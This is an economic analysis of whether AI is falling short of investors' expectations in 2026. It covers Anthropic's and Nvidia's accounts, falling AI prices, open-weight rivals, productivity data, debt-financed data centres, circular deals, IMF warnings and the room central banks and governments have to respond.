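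In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described how her forecast for the year soon looked too low. In January the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra expected 24 hours by December. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the old test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

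Models were weaker at work that cannot be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but less well for choosing a research direction.

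AI also performs less well on real work than its test scores suggest. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

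Naam's comparison gives good reason to doubt that companies can leave AI unsupervised on 27-hour jobs. Progress does not appear to have stopped, though, since OpenAI's figure rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent. If AI falls short of investors' expectations, the cause is unlikely to be that models have stopped improving.

### What Anthropic earned

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The accounts are unusually good evidence on whether developing AI is profitable, because Anthropic has no large older business, like Google's advertising, whose profits could mask losses from AI. The table gives the main figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune.

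| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. Percentage growth naturally slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

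Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which also excludes pay in shares, implies a profit of about $2.5 billion.

That was only slightly more than in the second quarter, despite much higher revenue. Anthropic kept between 4 and 9 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as adjusted profit, depending on how it rounded its margins. It mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or a little over 3 percent. So costs held back profit more than price competition did that quarter.

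Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion has little to do with whether selling AI is profitable. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The increase made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

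The larger risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which totaled $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion was due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reported that the total excluded an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, and without further growth the first year's commitments would use up all of it. If the remaining $825 billion were spread over ten years, it would come to about $83 billion a year. Over five years it would be $165 billion a year, or 2.4 times current revenue. Even 10 percent growth a quarter would bring revenue to that level in a little over two years, although Anthropic would also have salaries and other costs to pay. The commitments therefore look manageable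 even if growth slows a lot, but not if it stops.

Anthropic's long-term contracts could improve its profits, because they should replace expensive short-term computing. The company has given up flexibility in return for a lower price.

### Nvidia and its customers

Much of the profit from the AI boom went to Nvidia, which sells the chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about double the figure a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centres. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion, which is 67 percent of its revenue and more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

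These results strongly suggest that companies were still investing in AI, but they do little to show that the investment was paying off, because Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending. Hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Specialised AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before.

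Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, an increase of 12 percent. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only 4 percent, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia assumed it would sell no data centre processors to China, so growth may not actually slow.

Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. On $130 billion of sales, that is about $4 billion less profit. The decline may be because the company had just begun shipping its new generation of systems, Vera Rubin, and new products often cost more to make at first. Competition could also explain it, and one quarter's forecast isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279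 billion to $390 billion, so if orders dropped, it would lose sales and still have to pay suppliers.

It is harder to judge what the hyperscalers earn from AI because their accounts mix it with advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. The gap Moody's found between their investment and their cash flow reflects how much they were spending and doesn't show what they would eventually earn on it.

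### Falling prices and close rivals

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

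Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66 percent a quarter. At that pace, a task that costs $1 at launch would cost 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. Two years after launch, prices were falling about half as fast. Roodman and Bye suggested that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology push the price down.

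Lower prices reduce profit margins only if costs fall more slowly. Tabarrok (2026) pointed out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers' models were also becoming cheaper to run at each level of performance. Customers also move on to better models, so Anthropic's revenue could grow 12-fold in a year when the price of older abilities fell 13-fold.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors may be keeping prices low by covering AI companies' losses. That is probably true for some companies, but it can't explain much of the fall in prices. Anthropic needed to charge only about 3 percent more to avoid its third-quarter operating loss. Even selling at half of cost only halves the price, whereas a 13-fold decline each year for three years lowers it by a factor of about 2,200.

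Rivals that give their models away threaten margins more directly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Other companies can sell access to it without paying to train it. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

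These models were also cheaper. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reported in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that the best open model in September scored three points below the leading closed one on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Mozilla found that both open and closed models could handle tasks of less than eight hours, but closed models were about four months ahead on longer ones.

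Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the best open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They described investors' fear that models would become a commodity, with disastrous effects on the leading developers' margins. Customers were already using open models on a large scale. Fireworks, which runs them for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in August. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside software developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown by then.

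A lead of three or four months is short for a company that has signed contracts lasting many years. Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers were still paying for the best model, since price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue very little. But if most customers decide that last quarter's model performance is good enough, developers will lose the premium that funds their next model. That would benefit businesses that use AI, and it is close to the situation the IMF described in April.

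### How the assumed life of a processor changes profits

A company's reported profit also depends on how long it assumes its processors will last, as Gourinchas and Adrian warned in January. The assumption affects when costs appear in the accounts, but not when the company pays them.

In the example below, a company buys $60 billion of processors, which bring in $20 billion a year after running costs.

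| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 years | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 years | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 years | $20 billion | None |

If the company assumes the processors will last six years but they are worthless after four, it reports $40 billion of profit over those four years, then has to record a $20 billion loss for the value still in its accounts. Its total profit after the loss is $20 billion, the same as if it had assumed four years from the start. Before the loss is recorded, investors who pay 20 times yearly profit would have valued the business at $200 billion instead of $100 billion.

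Moody's expected the six big cloud companies to invest $800 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that buys computing equipment, depreciating that year's equipment over four years instead of six would lower the companies' combined yearly profit by about $44 billion.

Old processors probably hold their value for longer than the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI performance might suggest. Roodman and Bye found that AI performance was getting cheaper six times faster than computing itself, so most of the decline must have come from better models and software, which can often run on older chips. The high price of short-term computing also suggests that owners of existing equipment could still charge a lot for it in late 2026, though they would lose that advantage if the shortage ended.

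### Why productivity figures show so little

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, but it was about the same as the average since the late 1940s and faster than the roughly 1.5 percent a year between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when businesses were learning to use computers and the internet, productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year.

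A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share was more than 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed said AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had not risen.

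McKinsey's figure can be higher than the Census Bureau's because the two surveyed different groups of companies. McKinsey's figure is also an imperfect measure of productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to do the same work in less time, competition may force them all to lower their fees. The firms would be more productive and their clients would benefit, but none of the firms would report a higher profit.

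Even useful AI would have only a small effect on national productivity figures at this stage. If the quarter of businesses using AI produce a quarter of output, use it for a fifth of their work, and get 20 percent more done per hour on that work, total output per hour would rise by 1 percent (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2). Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which often changes by more than a point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

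Gains also lag behind adoption because people have to check what AI produces. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, a model succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes two hours. The person spends two hours checking and, half the time, another ten doing the task themselves. That averages seven hours, so AI saves three. If checking takes five hours, AI saves nothing. If checking takes two hours and the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, AI saves six hours.

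Larger gains usually require a company to reorganise its work. Early factories gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. During such changes, a company pays staff to retrain and rebuild its systems, so hours worked rise before output does, and measured productivity can fall for a time.

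Economists can't yet isolate AI's effect in the national data for other reasons too. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment of any kind, so the data centre boom can raise it even if AI isn't useful. It also rises when employers cut hours in a weak job market, or when low-productivity firms close. Comparing industries that use a lot of AI with those that use little doesn't fully solve the problem, because productivity grew faster at computing firms than at most others long before ChatGPT. The 2.1 percent figure is therefore consistent with a small gain from AI or none, but it rules out a boom on the scale of the late 1990s so far.

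### Figures that would show a shortfall

The table lists figures that would help show whether AI is falling short. The thresholds are rough judgements, and a bad reading on one figure could have other causes.

| Figure | Late 2026 | Sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue growth per quarter | 47% | Well below 10% for several quarters |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | 15%, down from 19% | No recovery as long-term contracts replace short-term computing |
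| Nvidia's revenue per week | $8.9 billion | A fall lasting two quarters or more |
| Price of short-term computing | Well above long-term contracts | A drop below them, which would suggest idle data centres |
| Assumed life of processors | Varies by company | Large companies shorten it or write off equipment early |
| Companies reporting an effect on operating profit | 37%, flat | Still flat after another year or two of wider use |
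| Growth in US output per hour | 2.1% | About 1.5% or less for several years while AI use spreads |

If Anthropic's margin kept falling while more of its customers reported higher profits, that would point to the risk in the April WEO that AI could be useful to the economy but disappointing for its investors. If the margin kept falling and the companies using AI reported no benefit, the shortfall would be closer to the IMF's October bust scenario. Investors would probably react to the profit figures first, since companies publish them every quarter, but telling the two cases apart may take several years of productivity data.

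## How debt and limited policy room could worsen a correction

A fall in share prices does more damage when companies and investors have borrowed heavily. In January 2026 AI companies were still paying for much of their investment out of profits. By October the IMF had counted $650 billion of debt in 14 deals between AI companies, and two of its officials, Vamvakidis and Wu, wrote that policymakers had "much less room" than in the past to support the economy after a shock. That is clearly true of government budgets, but central banks probably had more room to cut interest rates than the warning implies.

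### Why borrowed money makes a fall worse

Suppose a company spends $10 billion of its profits on a data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. Its shareholders lose $6 billion, but nobody can demand money from the company as a result. If it had borrowed $8 billion of the cost, it would still owe interest on the full $8 billion. If it can't pay, it defaults, and lenders whose only claim is on the data centre lose half their money.

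Lenders then cut back on loans to customers who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. After losing $1 billion, it has $99 billion of loans and $7 billion of capital. To get its capital back to 8 percent of its loans without raising new money, it has to cut its lending by another $11.5 billion, to $87.5 billion.

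Investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when prices fall. Suppose an investor puts in $100 and borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares. If prices fall by 20 percent, the shares are worth $160 and the investor still owes $100. If the lender limits loans to half the portfolio's value, the investor has to sell $40 of shares, a quarter of the holding, to repay enough of the loan. Those sales push prices down further for everyone else who has borrowed.

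Leveraged exchange-traded funds promise a multiple of the daily return on a share or index. To keep that multiple, they have to buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall each day. In the April 2026 GFSR, the IMF cited reports that these funds had contributed to a 12 percent one-day fall in South Korea's main share index early in the Iran war. Its own statistical analysis linked the funds to larger price swings only when markets were already under stress. The funds are still small compared with the whole stock market, but Vamvakidis and Wu noted in October that investors had been borrowing to buy AI shares in particular.

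In April, the IMF also estimated a 5 percent chance that world growth over the following year would be below 0.75 percent. If financial conditions tightened sharply and credit growth dropped to its average before the AI boom, it estimated a 5 percent chance that the world economy would shrink by more than 0.5 percent. The IMF designed this scenario around the war, so it is only a rough guide to an AI bust.

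### From profits to borrowing

The April GFSR includes a July 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley of how companies would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centres through 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash flow would cover $1.4 trillion. About 40 percent of the total would be debt, made up of $800 billion in private credit, $200 billion in corporate bonds and $150 billion in securities backed by data centres or their income. Private equity, venture capital and similar investors would supply the other $350 billion.

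Morgan Stanley's forecast of bond financing for data centres through 2028 soon looked too low. Nine hyperscalers raised $122 billion from bond markets in 2025 alone, nearly half of all bond issuance by technology companies, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD*, a summary of a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That is already about 60 percent of the forecast total, though some of the money may have been spent on other things.

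The OECD report projected that these companies would invest $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $820 billion a year. Moody's later forecast almost $820 billion for six companies in 2026 alone, so they will probably need to borrow more than the OECD figure implies.

| Form of financing | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $122 billion | Nine hyperscalers' issuance in 2025 |
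| Private credit | $800 billion | Morgan Stanley's forecast for data centres through 2028 |
| Securities backed by data centres | $46 billion | Issuance from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Leases | About $1 trillion | Leases that large cloud companies had signed but not yet begun in mid-2026, from Moody's |
| Debt in circular deals | $650 billion | 14 deals since 2023 |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some data centres twice. For example, if a developer borrows from a private credit fund to build a data centre and then leases it to a hyperscaler, the loan would be in one row and the lease in another.

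In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to develop its Hyperion campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. Meta rents the campus on leases that initially run for four years, and it guaranteed the investors part of the site's value in case Meta leaves. The arrangement lets Meta avoid putting the full cost on its balance sheet, but Meta could still bear some of the loss if the site falls in value.

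Private credit funds lend directly to companies, using money from insurers, pension funds and increasingly from individuals. They were already under strain in April, and Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited withdrawals from some of their funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The IMF tested several funds that aim to let investors withdraw up to 5 percent of their money each quarter. Under mild stress, they could meet withdrawals for about 9 to 11 quarters, but their cash would run out after 5 to 7 quarters if they could not raise more secured loans. Funds of this kind held only about a fifth of direct loans, so the IMF thought the wider damage would be limited.

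These lenders can also lose money if AI does well. Roughly a fifth of direct loans had gone to software companies, whose products AI might replace. Loans to data centres are more likely to go bad if AI disappoints. A fund with both types of loan has some protection, because the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But a general credit squeeze would hurt both, and many of the weakest software companies have loans to refinance by 2028.

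### Circular deals

In a circular deal, an AI company receives money from a supplier and promises to buy that supplier's products. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced such a deal in November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The full investments would total $15 billion, half of what Anthropic committed to spend.

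Such deals can be sound. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and Anthropic has plenty of paying customers. But the deals are risky because a supplier's sales, investments and sometimes its own debts come to depend on the same customer. During the dot-com boom, network equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecom companies money to buy their equipment. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future orders.

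Vamvakidis and Wu described the same problem in the 14 deals that the IMF reviewed. If a company that received investment from its suppliers runs into trouble, the suppliers expect less revenue, their stakes in the company lose value, and the debt in the deals becomes riskier. These three effects are probably the "triple whammy" that Wu mentioned in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

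The $1.4 trillion in that headline is the value of future purchases that companies had promised their suppliers. Financing totaled $950 billion, made up of $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. That covers about 68% of the promised purchases, so the other $450 billion would have to come from paying customers or new investors. By mid-November Georgieva put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*. Her estimate is consistent with the October one, with perhaps a little growth.

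Circular deals also seem to have raised share prices. In the April GFSR, the IMF studied seven listed companies at the centre of the deals: Amazon, AMD, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. After removing the effect of the overall market, it found that their shares gained about 12 percent on average between early September and the end of December 2025. It attributed 7 percentage points of that gain to the shares moving more closely together. Its simulations suggest that this closer movement would also make a fall steeper. The estimate doesn't prove that the deals caused the shares to move together, because good news about AI would also lift all seven at once.

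### What unlisted companies hide

Some of the most important customers in these deals, including OpenAI and xAI in the IMF's April account, were unlisted. An unlisted company can keep its accounts private, while a listed US company has to publish them every quarter. Investors reprice listed shares throughout the trading day, but an unlisted company's estimated value may not change between funding rounds. Outsiders learned the size of Anthropic's commitments only because it was preparing to list.

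A chain of lenders can hide losses even when each contract is sound. A pension fund might invest in a private credit fund, which lends to a data centre developer, which rents to a cloud company, which sells computing to an unlisted AI developer. If the AI developer can't raise more money, the pension fund may lose some of its savings, even though its managers never chose to invest in AI and could see only a loan to a property company.

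Private loans are rarely traded, so the funds that make them also estimate what they are worth. If a fund is slow to recognise losses, investors who withdraw early are paid too much and those who stay bear more of the losses. That gives investors a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Other lenders also can't tell which funds are in difficulty, so they may avoid all of them.

The financial stability box in the IMF's January 2026 Update gave two examples of the results of poor disclosure outside AI, the bankruptcies of Tricolor (a car dealer and lender) and First Brands (a maker of car parts). Both bankruptcies exposed opaque financing, weak governance and careless lending. The IMF thought such weaknesses had become more common as nonbank lenders grew, although investors treated the two bankruptcies as isolated cases.

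### How the IMF's assessment changed during 2026

In the January box, the IMF was mainly concerned about transparency. Some AI companies had high debts, and insurance against their default had become more expensive. Circular deals made it harder to judge who owned what and how much it was worth.

In April the IMF said that hyperscalers had strong finances and that investors were keen to buy their bonds. The war might slow AI investment, but the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". The IMF was more worried about what would happen later if companies kept borrowing and their equipment wore out or went out of date too soon.

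It estimated that ten hyperscalers were spreading the cost of their property and equipment over an average of about seven years. Those assets were worth 46 percent of yearly revenue, so depreciation equaled about 6.6 percent of revenue (46 ÷ 7). If the cost were spread over three years instead, depreciation would equal 15.3 percent. The increase of almost 9 points is close to the IMF's own estimate that profit margins would fall by a little more than 9 points. If the companies borrowed to replace their equipment, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The calculation includes buildings, which last longer than three years, so this is closer to a worst case than a likely outcome.

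By October the IMF ranked an AI correction among the three most prominent risks to financial stability, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. It expected any correction to spread through the financing links between AI companies and through investors who owned their shares and debt. Insurers and pension funds had bought more assets that are hard to sell, and many relied on the same asset managers, so they might all try to sell at once. Direct lenders had also promised loans on demand, and if many borrowers asked for them in a crisis, the lenders would have little money left for anyone else.

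The IMF tested the world's banks against a combination of an energy shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led fall in markets. Yicai, in a summary of the October Global Financial Stability Report, reported that the banking system as a whole withstood the test. But banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. Because the test combined several shocks, it doesn't show that AI losses alone would leave those banks short of capital.

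The IMF thought households were unlikely to cause a financial crisis because they had less debt and more wealth than in earlier years.

### Which borrowers are not profitable

The obvious reply to these warnings is that the largest borrowers make a lot of money. The IMF acknowledged in October that the core AI companies had been profitable so far. Its April GFSR examined 73 companies in the AI industry and found that hyperscalers earned 61 percent of the group's revenue and owed 55 percent of its debt. Chip designers and manufacturers were also in good shape.

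Investors saw large differences in default risk even among the hyperscalers. Insuring $10 million of debt against default cost $20,000 a year for the safest company and $160,000 for the riskiest. The IMF found weaker finances among power producers and the smaller companies that operate data centres or rent out processors. These companies have fewer other businesses to fall back on, and many depend on a handful of large customers. The IMF did not consider them important enough to endanger the financial system on their own.

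The AI developers are the other weak group. OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, and Anthropic moved from an operating profit to a loss in the third quarter of 2026. Other companies' expected profits depend partly on the purchases these developers have promised to make. If the $1.4 trillion of commitments covered seven years and the buyers could pay only half, suppliers would lose about $100 billion of revenue a year. That would hurt companies like Microsoft and Nvidia but probably not bankrupt them. A data-centre builder that had borrowed to serve a single AI company could easily fail.

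### Whether central banks could cut interest rates

In January, Gourinchas and Adrian called for a "speedy reduction in policy rates" if AI disappointed and demand fell. If the boom continued and pushed up prices, they said, rates would have to rise. The IMF's Update, published the same day, was more cautious about cuts. It suggested that central banks facing weak demand "might consider a gradual reduction in policy rates", but only where inflation was at or close to its target.

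The boom continued, and the war also raised energy prices. In October the IMF forecast world inflation of 4.7 percent, up from the 3.8 percent it had forecast for 2026 in January. US inflation was 3.7 percent in September and the Federal Reserve was raising rates, so the United States no longer met the Update's condition for cuts. According to Santander's *International Monetary Fund*, the October GFSR concluded that both monetary and fiscal policy had less capacity than during much of the past two decades.

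That comparison is a little misleading for monetary policy. US interest rates were close to zero for about nine of those 20 years, which left almost no room to cut them. In late 2026 rates were well above zero, and inflation was the obstacle to cutting them.

The Federal Reserve has cut rates quickly with inflation this high before. US inflation was also 3.7 percent in January 2001, when it began to cut after the dot-com crash. By the end of that year, it had lowered its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent, and inflation had fallen to 1.6 percent, mostly because energy became cheaper. Inflation without food and energy was still about 2.7 percent in December 2001 and took another two years to fall to 1.1 percent. The Federal Reserve could cut early because it expected weak demand to bring inflation down later.

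A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a rough idea of how far it might cut after an AI bust. Under the rule, a central bank lowers its rate by 1.5 points for each point that inflation falls and by another 0.5 points for each percent that output drops below its normal level. In the IMF's October bust scenario, US output is 1.8 percent below the baseline. If each percent of lost output reduced inflation by 0.2 points, inflation would be about 0.4 points lower, and the rule would give:

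(1.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 1.5 percentage points

That would be a substantial cut, though less than a third of the one in 2001. The IMF wrote in January that the AI investment boom was probably raising the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If the boom ended, the neutral rate would fall, and the Federal Reserve could cut by more than that without adding to inflation. A weaker dollar would leave less room to cut by making US imports more expensive, as would another jump in oil prices.

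Lower policy rates might also help borrowers less than they used to. Companies and home buyers mostly pay interest linked to long-term bond yields, which central banks do not set directly. From 2009 to 2020, US government bonds gained value whenever share prices fell sharply, so long-term borrowing became cheaper when the economy needed it. The IMF found that since 2020 bonds had often fallen along with shares. If investors were worried about inflation or government debt during an AI bust, long-term rates could stay high even if central banks cut policy rates.

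Central banks can calm a panic without lowering rates, by lending to solvent institutions that are short of cash. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending programme for banks, then raised interest rates ten days later, with inflation at about 5 percent. In April 2026 the IMF advised central banks to have such facilities ready, though it had warned in January that repeated rescues could encourage investors to take more risk. Emergency loans also can't make unprofitable data centres profitable.

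### Why government budgets have less room

A fall in demand makes rate cuts easier to justify but worsens government budgets. Tax revenue drops, especially from gains on shares, while spending on unemployment benefits rises. Economists call these changes automatic stabilisers because they support household incomes without new legislation. The IMF wanted governments to let them work and to keep any extra help temporary and limited to those most in need.

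The United States entered the dot-com bust with much stronger public finances than it had in 2025. In 2000 the federal government ran a surplus of about 2.3 percent of GDP, and its debt to the public was about a third of GDP. By 2004, after a recession, tax cuts and higher military spending, it ran a deficit of about 3.4 percent. In 2025 the deficit was about 6 percent of GDP and the debt was about equal to GDP. A swing of the same size would raise the deficit to nearly 12 percent.

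In January the IMF projected that public debt worldwide would exceed 100 percent of GDP by the end of the decade. It warned in October that countries with high debts might struggle to protect consumers from another large rise in oil prices, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界. A government that had already borrowed heavily for energy subsidies would have less room to borrow in an AI bust.

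Rate cuts would restore some of this room because governments in the largest advanced economies have been issuing shorter-term debt, which they would refinance at lower rates sooner. An AI bust would also reduce the large supply of AI bonds that, according to Yicai, was competing with government bonds for investors' money. Neither would help much if investors demanded higher yields because they doubted that governments could control their deficits.

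Poorer countries have the least protection. In emerging economies with the weakest credit ratings, local banks' holdings of government debt rose from 15 percent of their assets before the pandemic to 20 percent in 2025. If one of these governments could not pay its debts, the country's banks would lose money when the government could least afford to rescue them.

### Supervising the lenders

Gourinchas and Adrian wanted strict supervision of lenders whether the boom continued or collapsed. Of all their advice, this depends least on inflation or public debt, because supervisors can ask a bank to hold more capital without spending public money. In October Vamvakidis and Wu recommended requiring banks to hold extra capital against their exposure to AI and private credit, and limiting how much of that exposure any bank could concentrate in one sector.

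Extra capital would reduce the cut in lending to other borrowers. Suppose the bank with $100 billion of loans had $10 billion of capital instead of $8 billion, and its supervisor allowed it to use the additional $2 billion in a crisis. It could lose $1 billion and still have $9 billion, more than 8 percent of its loans, so it would not have to cut lending. However, the bank would probably lend less, or charge more, during the boom.

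Stricter rules for banks could also push more AI lending into private credit funds, where supervisors have less authority and information. In April the IMF therefore called for better data on nonbank lenders, stress tests for them where possible, and faster recognition of losses on private loans. These measures take time to set up, and they work best if they are in place before a correction. Raising capital requirements after AI shares had fallen would force lenders to cut credit further.

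## World growth and AI markets in 2026

The world economy was on course to grow more slowly in 2026 than the IMF had forecast in January because war in the Middle East cut oil supplies, not because of an AI shortfall. Demand for AI equipment supported growth in the countries that make it. AI shares fell sharply in October and November and had regained only part of the loss by 4 December, but the fall came too late in the year to change growth in 2026 by much.

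### The IMF's four forecasts

| Published | World growth in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | 3.3% | Technology investment offset the effect of tariffs |
| 14 April | 3.1% | War in the Middle East |
| 8 July | 3.0% | Expensive energy, partly offset by AI investment |
| 13 October | 3.1% | AI-linked economies offset those hurt by the war |

The IMF would probably have raised its forecast in April if not for the war in Iran. World growth had reached an annualised 3.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and the IMF wrote that this better performance had prepared the way for upward revisions. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026).

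The April and October forecasts are the same, but their assumptions are very different. In April the IMF assumed that the disruption would fade by mid-2026. In October it assumed that the strait would stay closed until March 2027. The world economy was therefore coping with a much longer energy shock than the IMF had assumed in April.

On 4 December the OECD also raised its forecast for global growth in 2026, from 2.9 to 3.2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). All these figures are still forecasts, since full data for 2026 will not be available until well into 2027.

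The October forecast has world growth falling from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026. This drop of 0.4 percentage points matches the 0.4 percent in the IMF's AI scenario only by coincidence, because the IMF measured its figure from the January baseline, not from the previous year. The October forecast is only 0.2 points below that baseline.

Even the 0.2-point figure overstates the shortfall. In January the IMF estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.3 percent in 2025, and it later raised that estimate to 3.5 percent. Growth of 3.3 percent in both 2025 and 2026 would leave output 6.7 percent higher than in 2024, as would growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2026. Unless the IMF also revised its figures for 2024, its forecast for world output in 2026 was about the same as it had been in January.

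### What the war cost

The IMF estimated that the closure of the strait would have taken 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026 if nobody had adapted, according to figures Xinhua reported in October. Gulf producers rerouted some of their oil, other countries produced more, and buyers used up inventories. The world economy also needs less oil per unit of output than it once did. Together these factors reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

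Adding 0.3 percentage points back to the October forecast gives 3.4 percent, slightly above the January baseline. This estimate is rough because tariffs, interest rates and government spending also changed, but it fits the IMF's account of an economy that was doing well before the war. It leaves no obvious gap in growth to attribute to an AI shortfall.

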